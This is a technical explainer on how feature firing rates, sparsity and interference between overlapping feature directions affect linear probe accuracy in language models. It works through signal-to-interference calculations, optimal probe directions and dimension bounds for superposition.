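# How feature frequency, sparsity and interference affect linear probe accuracy

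## Features, linear probes and four meanings of "rare"

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity encodes some property of the input. For a language model, the property might be that a text is in French, that its tone is positive, or that the person it mentions plays the trumpet. Probes detect some properties almost perfectly and others poorly. Frequency might explain the difference, because some properties appear millions of times during training and others only a handful of times, and the network may represent the rare ones more weakly. But researchers use "frequency", and its near-opposite "sparsity", for several different quantities, which affect probes in different ways.

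### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one such list per token at every layer. A list of d numbers can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space, and the geometry of these vectors limits how well a probe can work.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by its own weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared such probes to thermometers because they could fit them separately at many places in an image classifier without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the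 last block of layers. A layer can't hold more information about the image than the layer before it, so the later layers must have put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

A low score therefore does not show that the information is missing. A high score can also mislead, because a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, the control task, in which experimenters give each word a random label and measure how well a probe learns those labels. A high score also does not show that the network uses the property. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the direction the probe found and measuring how the network's performance changes.

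Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe labels correctly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Precision is the share of examples labelled positive that really are positive. Unlike accuracy and precision, AUC does not depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold, which is why *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used it throughout a comparison of probing methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

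### Features as directions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that gives every text a number. For example, a feature could be 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it is not. The definition refers only to the text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. A feature is active on a text when its value is not zero.

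Under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions, the activations x on a given text are a weighted sum of arrows:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here m is the number of features, zᵢ is the value of feature i, and aᵢ is its representation vector, the arrow that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. A probe for feature i has a list of weights bᵢ, its probe vector, and outputs the inner product of bᵢ with x. The inner product of two arrows is positive when they point roughly the same way, zero when they stand at right angles and negative when they point apart. Multiplying out the sum gives

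⟨bᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The term before the plus sign is the signal. Everything after it is interference, the part of the reading that comes from features other than the target. When feature j is present, it raises the reading for feature i if ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is positive and lowers it if ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is negative.

A feature's probe vector doesn't have to point in the same direction as its representation vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not perpendicular. If the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy vector, and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat vector, each probe reads its own feature without error.

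That remedy stops working when features outnumber dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. For example, five features in a plane can be represented by arrows of length 1, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of about 0.31, while arrows two places apart have an inner product of about −0.81. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and a probe points along the first arrow, the probe outputs 1 when only the first feature is active. The output drops to 0.19 when one of the two features farthest from it is also active, and it is 0.62 when only the first feature's two neighbours are active. Because the output can be higher when the first feature is absent than when it is present, no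 threshold classifies every case correctly. Turning the probe helps little, since in a plane it can be perpendicular to only one of the other four arrows.

Elhage and colleagues obtained this pentagon by training small networks to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then recover them. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and the five feature directions in the trained networks formed a regular pentagon. Unlike a linear probe, these networks had a final step that set negative numbers to zero, which removed much of the interference.

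A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how much that step can matter with an even smaller example. Two yes-or-no features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions along it. When both are rare enough, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers them almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the same distinction between linear representation, where features add as vectors, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. Garg and colleagues define linear accessibility precisely, requiring the probe's output to be within a stated error ε of the feature's true value on every text in a given set.

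### Four quantities behind one word

| Quantity | Definition | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Share of inputs on which one feature is active | A feature and a body of text |
| Active count (k) | Number of features active on the same input | A single input |
| Corpus frequency | How often an entity, or a subject together with an object, occurs in the pretraining data | A training corpus |
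| Positive rate | Share of positive examples in the data for training or testing a probe | A probe's data set |

Arabic script, a measured example of a low firing rate, made up 0.13% of tokens in the training data of the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One of the learned directions responded mainly to Arabic script: 81% of the tokens on which it was active were Arabic, a share that ranged from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. A firing rate taken from an autoencoder is therefore the rate of a learned direction, which may differ somewhat from the rate of the property the direction is named after.

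*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figures for the active count. It trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. In all three, fewer than 300 directions were active on the average token. The true count could well be higher, because the training penalises activity and the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained.

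The average active count equals the sum of all the features' firing rates. Fewer than 300 active directions out of a million therefore means an average firing rate below 0.03%. Arabic script, at 0.13%, is fairly common by comparison, though the two figures come from different models. This relation holds only for averages, so a feature that almost never fires may still fire on an input where many other features are active, or on one where few are. Most of the toy-network experiments by Elhage and colleagues don't separate firing rate from active count, because all features share a single firing rate, and lowering it also lowers the active count. With five independent features at 5% each, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs.

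The word "sparse" is most confusing here because it describes two situations that can have opposite effects on a probe. A probe benefits when the other features are rarely active, because they seldom interfere. But when the target feature itself is rarely active, the network may have given it a poorer direction, which may make the probe less accurate.

Corpus frequency concerns names and facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) count how often the subject and object of a fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", occur in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text that a model processes at once. They use these co-occurrences as a proxy for statements of the fact. The result is an absolute count rather than a share of the data. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the 100 billion tokens used to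 train the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, or about 130 million tokens, whereas the counts at issue for a single fact run to a few thousand.

The experimenter chooses the positive rate, and changing it does not alter the network or its directions. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) probes a language model for six properties that differ in how common they are, including French, computer code and legal text. It uses 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative examples for each property, drawn from the Pile, a large public collection of text, so guessing scores 50% however common the property is in the collection. Kantamneni and colleagues also used balanced data as their standard condition, then varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data.

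Suppose someone probes for Arabic script with a balanced set of 4,000 tokens. The feature's firing rate is 0.13%, but its positive rate in this set is 50%, nearly 400 times as high. If the experimenter had sampled tokens at random instead, a probe that always predicted "no" would have been 99.87% accurate. The script appeared some 130 million times in the network's training data. On any given Arabic token, a few other features may be active, or a few hundred, and the surrounding sentence may name a poet who appears only twice in the corpus. The feature is "rare" in the sense that its firing rate is low, but that description doesn't tell us its positive rate, how often it occurred in training, how many other features are active with it, or how unusual its context is.

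### The argument for a frequency effect

The case for expecting rare things to decode badly is seldom spelled out in full. It needs five premises:

1. A linear readout of one feature also picks up other features that are active on the same input.
2. Training gives rarely active features shorter directions, or directions that overlap more with those of other features.
3. The signal of a rarely active feature is therefore weaker relative to the interference.
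4. The accuracy of a probe follows that ratio of signal to interference.
5. Corpus frequency does for facts what firing rate does for features.

The conclusion is that rare features, and facts about rare entities, decode worse than common ones.

Premise 1 follows almost entirely from algebra. If the activations are a sum of feature vectors and there are more of these vectors than dimensions, no set of probe vectors can cancel the interference for every feature at once. The algebra doesn't show whether the remaining interference is large enough to matter. Premise 2 is about what training does, and its main support comes from the pentagon networks. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the rest, the other four directions moved closer to it, and at a low enough rate the network stopped representing it. They say it is very unclear how far such results apply to real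 networks.

Premise 3 doesn't necessarily follow from premise 2. A short representation vector does no harm by itself, since a probe can compensate with larger weights. Larger weights magnify interference in the same proportion, though, so a short vector is a handicap only if the other features still contribute as much as before along the probe's direction. Overlap between representation vectors doesn't necessarily prevent an accurate reading either, because a probe can use a direction that avoids a competing feature, as the cat and happy example showed. Garg and colleagues stress that a feature's representation vector has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' probe vectors, whatever its angle to their representation vectors. A rare feature that overlaps with many others may therefore still have a direction along which a probe can read it with little interference.

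Premise 4 leaves out the probe's training data. Positive examples of a feature with a low firing rate are hard to collect, so a probe may do badly only because it was trained on too few of them, even if the network represents the feature well. Training on 2,000 positive examples for every property, instead of on a random sample of text, removes this confound.

Premise 5 draws an analogy between two different kinds of frequency. A firing rate describes a property that many inputs can share, while a corpus frequency describes one entity or pair of names. An obscure trumpeter appears rarely in the corpus, but he shares the property "plays the trumpet" with famous trumpeters, so a probe for it may have plenty of signal, provided that the network has connected the property with his name. Merullo and colleagues found a strong correlation between corpus frequency and linear structure, but they measured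 how well a linear map approximates the model's own computation from subject to object. They derive the map from the model's derivatives instead of training it on labelled examples, as one trains a probe, so a probe could still detect a fact that does badly on their measure.

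## How overlapping features add noise to a linear readout

The interference in a probe's output varies from input to input because different features are active on each. In the output, this variation looks the same as a change in the target feature, so it acts as noise, and one can calculate its variance and the errors it causes.

### The variance of the interference

As before, the interference in the output of the probe for feature i is

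Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

Suppose that the features vary independently of one another, and subtract from each zⱼ its average value, so that it is centred on zero. The subtraction shifts the output by a constant, which a change of threshold makes up for. Variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The variance of the interference is then

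Σⱼ≠ᵢ Var(zⱼ)⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩²

If feature j is always 0 or 1 and is active on a fraction pⱼ of inputs, Var(zⱼ) equals pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is close to pⱼ when the feature is rare. An overlapping feature active on 1% of inputs therefore adds about ten times as much variance to the readout as one with the same overlap active on 0.1%.

The target feature's own firing rate does not appear in the formula. A feature active on one input in ten and a feature active on one in a million have equally noisy probe outputs if their vectors have the same length and the same overlaps with everything else. A rare feature can be decoded less accurately than a common one only if something else differs, such as the length of its vector, its overlaps, or the number of examples available for training its probe.

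Real features aren't fully independent, and every correlated pair adds a term to the sum that can raise or lower the total. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), treating interference as noise is reasonable when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

### Random directions and the signal-to-interference ratio

The formula also needs the overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, and nobody has a full list of them for a large language model. A common approximation assumes that all the vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. Its inner product with any other vector of length 1 behaves like a single coordinate, since we can rotate the axes so that one lies along the other vector. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, the order of magnitude that *Evidence for feature-specific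 error correction in LLMs* (2026) also gives for random vectors.

If k other features are active, each with value 1, the interference is a sum of k such overlaps, with variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d). *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives k/d as an upper bound on the variance for any feature values between −1 and 1.

In a trained network, the feature directions are fixed and the set of active features changes, but the noise variance is nearly the same. If a million features each fire on 0.01% of inputs, 100 are active on average. Each feature contributes a variance of about 0.0001/d, so the total is about 100/d.

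Here, the signal-to-interference ratio is the gap between the probe's average output when the target is active and when it is inactive, divided by the standard deviation of the interference. For random directions and a target of size 1, the ratio is √(d/k). *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) gives √(N/(M + σ²)) for computer memories that store M items as one sum of random vectors in N dimensions, where σ² is the variance of any noise added at retrieval. Without that added noise, the two expressions have the same form.

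We can convert the ratio into an accuracy if we assume that the interference follows a bell curve and the threshold lies halfway between the two average outputs. The readout then makes an error whenever interference shifts its output toward the other average by more than half the gap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones, equals Φ(half the ratio), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

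### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Let d be 4,096, a common width for language models with about seven billion parameters. Its square root is 64, so a typical overlap between two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. The target feature adds 1 to the output when active, and the threshold is one half.

| Other active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Signal-to-interference ratio | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
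|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 12.8 | over 99.99% | over 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 6.4 | 99.9% | over 0.9999 |
| 400 | 0.313 | 3.2 | 94.5% | 0.988 |
| 1,600 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 78.8% | 0.871 |

As more features become active, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls quickly. Going from 100 active features to 400 only doubles the noise but makes errors about 80 times as frequent, because the threshold is then 1.6 standard deviations from each class's average instead of 3.2.

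A shorter target vector has a similar effect. Suppose 100 other features are active and the target's representation vector has length 0.5, while all other vectors keep length 1. The gap shrinks to 0.5 and the best threshold moves to 0.25, again 1.6 standard deviations from each average. Balanced accuracy is 94.5%, the same as with 400 active features and a full-length vector.

The effect of a short vector therefore depends on how many other features are active. With 25 others, probe accuracy for a half-length target is still 99.9%, which few experiments could distinguish from the accuracy for a full-length one. With 400, it would fall to 78.8%. Even if networks do give rare features shorter vectors, probes may not reveal this on inputs with few active features.

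Rescaling the whole activation, unlike shortening one vector, multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Vompa makes this point about RMSNorm, a step in many language models that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. RMSNorm can still make a single threshold fit badly across different inputs. With d = 4,096 dimensions and normalisation to length √d, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1 on every input, while an active target adds about 6.4 if 100 features are active and 3.2 if 400 are. A threshold of 3.2, halfway for inputs with 100 active features, would miss half of the positives among inputs with 400.

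### Misses and false alarms

Positive interference can cause a false alarm by pushing the output above the threshold when the target feature is inactive, and negative interference can cause a miss by pulling the output below the threshold when the feature is active.

If k features are active on an input, an inactive target picks up interference from all k of them, but an active target only from the other k − 1, as Vompa points out. The difference is negligible when k is 100, where the standard deviations are 0.156 and 0.155 respectively. It is largest when k is 1. The active feature then has no interference, while the probe for every feature that overlaps with it gives a non-zero reading, so such inputs can cause false alarms but no misses.

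In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish alternating interference, where only one of two overlapping features is active, from simultaneous interference, where both are. If the features are independent and each fires at rate p, the frequency of alternating interference is roughly proportional to p when p is small, while that of simultaneous interference is p². At a rate of 1%, a given feature is active without the other on 0.99% of inputs, and both are active on 0.01%. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a network's nonlinear steps handle alternating interference fairly easily, so whether two features share dimensions depends largely on how much simultaneous interference hurts performance.

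When a probe is tested on balanced data, an independent competitor is active in 1% of inputs whether or not the target is active, so the gap between p and p² disappears. A competitor with a positive overlap raises the probe's output and can cause only false alarms, while one with a negative overlap lowers it and can cause only misses. Random directions produce both signs equally often, so the two kinds of error balance.

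False alarms and misses stop balancing when someone reads many features from the same activation. Suppose a layer holds a million features, of which 100 are active. At a threshold of one half, each probe is wrong about 0.07% of the time, which gives about 690 false alarms per input and almost no misses, because far more features are inactive than active. Raising the threshold to 0.74 reduces the false alarms to about one per input, but the probes then miss about five of the 100 active features. A single probe tested on a balanced data set has an error rate of 0.07%, which doesn't show how many false alarms occur when all the features are read together.

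### How a trained probe avoids a competitor

So far the probe has pointed along the target feature's own representation vector, but training can give it a different direction. Suppose two features in a plane have unit vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so a probe along a₁ picks up 60% of feature 2. The probe (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for feature 1, but it gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for feature 2, so feature 2 no longer interferes with the readout.

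However, this probe vector is longer. Its length is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, and it magnifies any other noise in the activations by that factor. The activations have such noise if they contain anything besides the listed features, which Shi and colleagues represent by adding a residual term to the sum of feature vectors. The table gives the total noise in the output of four probes that all return 1 for feature 1, assuming the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate.

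| Probe vector | Share of feature 2 in the output | Noise if feature 2 is active on 50% of inputs | Noise if it is active on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.361 | 0.209 |
| (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.12 | 0.241 | 0.234 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.52 | 0.329 | 0.208 |

The best direction for reading feature 1 depends on how often feature 2 is active. When feature 2 is common, removing it helps much more than the probe's extra length hurts, although a probe that leaves 12% of it in does slightly better. When feature 2 is rare, removing it makes the readout worse, and the best probe hardly changes direction.

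Radio engineers met this trade-off in mobile networks where many users transmit at once on the same frequencies, each with a code vector of their own. According to *Energy and Spectral Efficiencies Trade-off with Filter Optimization in Multiple Access Interference-Aware* (2012), a receiver that cancels the other users completely increases the background noise, while one that minimises the mean squared error takes both into account. In the notation used here, the quantity to maximise is

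⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩² / (σ²‖bᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Var(zⱼ)⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the background noise in each coordinate and ‖bᵢ‖ is the length of the probe vector. *Power control algorithms for CDMA networks based on large system analysis* (2007) states the same ratio for a radio receiver, with transmission powers in place of the variances.

The maximum has a simple form. Let N be the covariance matrix of everything in the activations except the target, so that it records how much the noise varies in each direction. Change coordinates by multiplying the activations by N^(−1/2), which makes the noise equally strong in all directions. The target's vector becomes N^(−1/2)aᵢ, and because no direction is now quieter than any other, the best probe points straight along it. Translating that probe back into the original coordinates brings in a second factor of N^(−1/2). The result is

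bᵢ ∝ N⁻¹aᵢ

and the highest achievable value of the ratio above is aᵢᵀN⁻¹aᵢ. Including the target's own variation in the covariance matrix changes the length of this probe vector but not its direction. The target's firing rate therefore has no influence on where the best probe points, whereas the firing rates of its competitors do.

Ordinary training comes close to this optimum. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looks for a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones. It reaches the same formula by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and multiplying by the inverse covariance. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and the two groups have equal covariance.

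A probe that classifies well may therefore be a poor guide to the direction the network uses. In the two-feature example, adding the vector (1, −0.75) to the activations raises feature 1 by about 1.56 but also lowers feature 2 by about 0.94. *The Geometry of Truth* tested such edits on Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, by shifting its activations along a probe's direction while it judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it judged true ones, or the reverse. With probes trained on statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false. The difference between the two means, which does not correct for covariance, scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both probes classified the Spanish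 statements about equally well. The gap nearly vanished in the larger Llama-2-70B, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the difference between means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

One can also recover the representation vector by multiplying the trained probe vector by the covariance matrix of the activations. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this conversion to classifiers of brain activity, whose raw weights have no direct physiological meaning. For the probe (1, −0.6) in the table above, when feature 2 is active half the time, the second coordinate of the product is 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0, so the product points along a₁, the correct direction.

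The inverse covariance gives large weights to directions in which the activations barely vary, so in a limited sample it amplifies an accidental correlation between such a direction and the target as much as a real one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by least squares, without a penalty on large weights, concentrated on these low-variance directions. The correlation between these directions and the target did not reappear in a fresh sample of prompts, and edits along them did not change the model's output in the way expected for the property.

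### When features outnumber dimensions

In d dimensions, a probe can be perpendicular to up to d − 1 other vectors and still respond to its target, if the target's vector isn't a weighted sum of the others.

A probe that responds to its target feature must also respond to at least one other feature if the other features' vectors span the whole d-dimensional space, as they generally do when there are at least d of them. The target's vector is then a weighted sum of the others, aᵢ = Σcⱼaⱼ, so the signal from a probe bᵢ is ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = Σcⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. If the probe were perpendicular to every other vector, each term in that sum would be zero, and so would the signal.

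When five features form a pentagon in a plane, a trained probe does no better than one that reads along the target feature's own direction, because the pentagon's symmetry means no other direction has a better ratio of signal to interference. The squared overlaps of the other four features with the target's direction add up to 1.5. If each feature fires independently 5% of the time, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.27, even for the best linear probe.

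With random directions and equal firing rates, the gain from training depends on how far the features outnumber the dimensions. If there are m features in total and m is greater than d, standard results on random matrices put the lowest achievable variance of the interference at about

(k/d)(1 − d/m)

With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, training the probe halves the variance of the interference. With a million features, training lowers the variance by only 0.4%, because a million equally active vectors fill the space so evenly that the interference is nearly the same in every direction. The figures for the 4,096-dimensional example therefore also hold for a trained probe if the interference comes from a very large number of equally rare features.

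Training can improve a probe more when features fire at unequal rates. Suppose that 1,000 common features each fire on 20% of inputs and a million rare ones each fire on 0.02%, so each group supplies 200 active features on average. A probe along the target's own vector has a balanced accuracy of about 95.4%. A probe perpendicular to all 1,000 common features keeps about three quarters of the target's squared length and raises the accuracy to about 97.5%. Most of the remaining noise comes from the rare features, which are too numerous to avoid. A probe can thus avoid interference from a limited number of common features more easily than from a large number of rare ones, even when both groups supply the same number of active features.

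Training can lower a linear readout's squared error without improving its AUC or accuracy. Shi and colleagues show that for evenly spread vectors, the best linear readout has a squared error m/d times smaller than a readout along the representation vectors themselves. For the pentagon, the factor is 2.5. But the best readout points in the same direction and only multiplies the output by 0.4. It ranks the inputs in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged, and so is its accuracy if the threshold is also multiplied by 0.4.

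Some noise cannot be removed by any probe, however few features there are. If an earlier layer represents one property as another, the error lies along the target's own vector, so a probe cannot separate it from the signal. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes the same problem in the brain, where cortical neurons inherit noise from their inputs that averaging over more neurons cannot remove.

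### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

All the accuracies above depend on the interference being normally distributed. This is approximately true when the interference is a sum of many independent terms of similar size, and radio engineers rely on the same reasoning. For systems with very many users and long random codes, *Randomly Spread CDMA* finds that the variance of the interference is enough to determine how well a linear receiver performs, whatever the distribution of the transmitted symbols. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) reports that a Gaussian formula predicts retrieval accuracy very closely for memories built from sums of random vectors.

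Vompa tested the bell-curve approximation on simulated features with random directions. The simulations used 2 to 24 active features out of 512 to 4,096, in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The predicted failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rare. Vompa also proves, without assuming a bell curve, that the probability of the interference exceeding t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2k). With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and t = 0.5, this bound is 1.2%, while the bell-curve approximation gives 0.14%.

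Both results assume random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Worst-case interference is also much larger than typical interference. If 100 active features each had an overlap of 1/64 with the probe, all of the same sign, the interference would be 1.56, ten times the standard deviation in the example. Guarantees that cover every possible combination of active features need more dimensions because they include such cases. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) takes this approach, using a limit on how much any two vectors overlap instead of the bell curve.

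The approximation is inaccurate when a few features dominate the sum. In the pentagon with firing rates of 5%, it predicts miss and false alarm rates of about 3% each for a probe along the first vector with its threshold midway between the two average outputs. The true rates are 8.8% for misses and 0.2% for false alarms. Misses are more common because a single active feature from the far side of the pentagon is enough to cause one, whereas a false alarm requires both neighbours to be active at once.

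A single very large value can dominate in the same way. A feature of size 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of size 1, but its overlap with a given probe is fixed, so it always shifts the output by the same amount. This may matter in practice because Vompa finds extreme outliers in language model activations.

The approximation applies most directly to the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the interference between two features in the residual stream depends simply on their inner product. Neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, which adds less predictable interference, so a probe on neuron outputs may do worse than the formula suggests.

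Rare competitors with a strong overlap are easy to overlook. In the earlier case of 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, adding one competitor that is active on 1% of inputs and has an overlap of 0.6 with the probe raises the standard deviation of the interference only from 0.156 to 0.167. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would give a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. The actual rate is about 0.8%, because the probe gives a false alarm on 74% of the negative examples where the competitor is active. The probe would still look excellent on a random test set, which would contain few such examples. Testing it only on these examples would reveal the high error rate.

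## How many features linear probes can read from one layer

The calculations so far fixed the number of dimensions and found how often a probe errs. One can instead fix the largest acceptable error and calculate how many dimensions a layer needs. That number depends on whether each feature must be read with a fixed weighted sum, and on whether the reading must succeed on every possible input or only on nearly all of them. If k features are active at once, fixed weighted sums that must succeed on every input need a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². Relaxing either requirement reduces this to roughly k.

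### Linear representation without linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues show that linearly represented features aren't always linearly accessible. When features share dimensions, the activations can be a weighted sum of feature vectors even if no fixed probe recovers each feature to within an error ε. Elhage and colleagues had earlier written that linear representation makes features linearly accessible, because a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step.

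*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a colour is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its amount. A probe along the red arrow outputs 0.5 for half-strength red alone, and also for full red with full green, because green contributes −0.5. These two mixtures are different points in the plane, (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and anyone who knows that at most two of red, green and blue are present can work out both amounts exactly. No other probe vector can isolate the amount of red, because it would have to be perpendicular to both green and blue, and in a plane only the zero vector is.

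If all three colours can be present at once, equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel. White and black then map to the same point, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

The general result for nonlinear readers comes from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse lists from a few measurements. With suitable feature vectors, k log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover every input with at most k active features out of m. One method that achieves this is basis pursuit. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The weight it effectively gives each activation depends on which features are active, so no fixed probe vector can do the same.

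### Fixed probes that must work on every input

For fixed probe vectors, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions of order

k² log m / ε²

is sufficient, and that for a fixed error ε no arrangement can manage with fewer than order

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

when m is larger than about 5k³/ε². The two expressions differ only by logarithmic factors. Since m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features a layer can store still grows exponentially with its width. What is expensive is having many features active at once.

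The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. Each coordinate of each feature vector is set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, and the same vectors are used as probes. The probability that two given vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). With enough dimensions, probably none of the roughly m²/2 pairs overlaps by more than μ. If μ = ε/k, at most k active features interfere with any probe, each by less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε whichever features are active. The required number of dimensions grows with k² because μ is squared in the exponent.

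Proving that no other arrangement does much better is harder, because the proof must also cover feature vectors that aren't nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding one common vector to every representation vector, three times as long as the original vectors. They add another common vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. The representation vectors then all point in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.9, and each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own representation vector. The probes still work, although this arrangement may need more dimensions.

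They look instead at the table of all inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between probe vectors and representation vectors. Its diagonal entries are the signals, all close to 1, and the other entries are the interference. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The table has rank at most d, because every entry is an inner product of two vectors in d dimensions. A 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a table of low rank with ones on the diagonal must have at least one sizeable entry elsewhere.
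2. The theorem also applies to any part of the table. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. With a million features and k = 10, that means every group of about 24,400.
3. Draw a link between each such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points, says that if every group of that size contains a link, there must be many links in total. There are enough for at least one probe to receive strong interference from 2k different features.
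4. At least k of those 2k features push the output in the same direction. On an input where exactly these k are active, the interference exceeds ε, so the probe fails.

Classifying a feature requires less than estimating its value, because the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound still holds for classification when the features are yes-or-no and each has its own threshold. Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help, provided the function never reverses the order of two values. The function's output is above a cutoff exactly when the weighted sum is above some other cutoff, so a plain linear probe could have made the same decision.

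This is consistent with the earlier example, in which two opposite features share one dimension and removing negative values recovers them far better than a linear readout does. Removing negative values improves the estimate of a feature's value. The probe was already accurate at detecting the feature, because a threshold of one half on the linear readout gives the correct answer whenever the two features are not active together.

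The number of features that can be active while a linear rule can still read the worst-placed one grows with width much as the theory predicts. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, computed this limit exactly for sets of random vectors with twice as many features as dimensions. It was 3, 4, 6 and 8 active features in 50, 100, 200 and 400 dimensions. Their fitted limit grows as the number of dimensions to the power 0.498, almost exactly the square root. Small networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their error learned vectors with slightly higher limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10. With the ordinary squared error, the worst-placed feature became unreadable as soon as two features were active, because the networks gave some features much shorter vectors than others.

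### Fixed probes that may fail occasionally

The k² requirement comes from inputs where all the interference has the same sign. A typical overlap is about 1/√d, so k overlaps with the same sign add up to about k/√d, and keeping that sum below a fixed error requires d proportional to k². When the signs are mixed, most of the interference cancels. The sum then has a standard deviation of √(k/d), as calculated earlier, so d proportional to k is enough.

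Vompa turns this into a guarantee for a whole layer. He fixes the set of active features, draws the feature directions at random, and uses the bound already given for a single probe, whose interference exceeds ε with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k). The probability that at least one of m probes exceeds it is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for d gives

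d = (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

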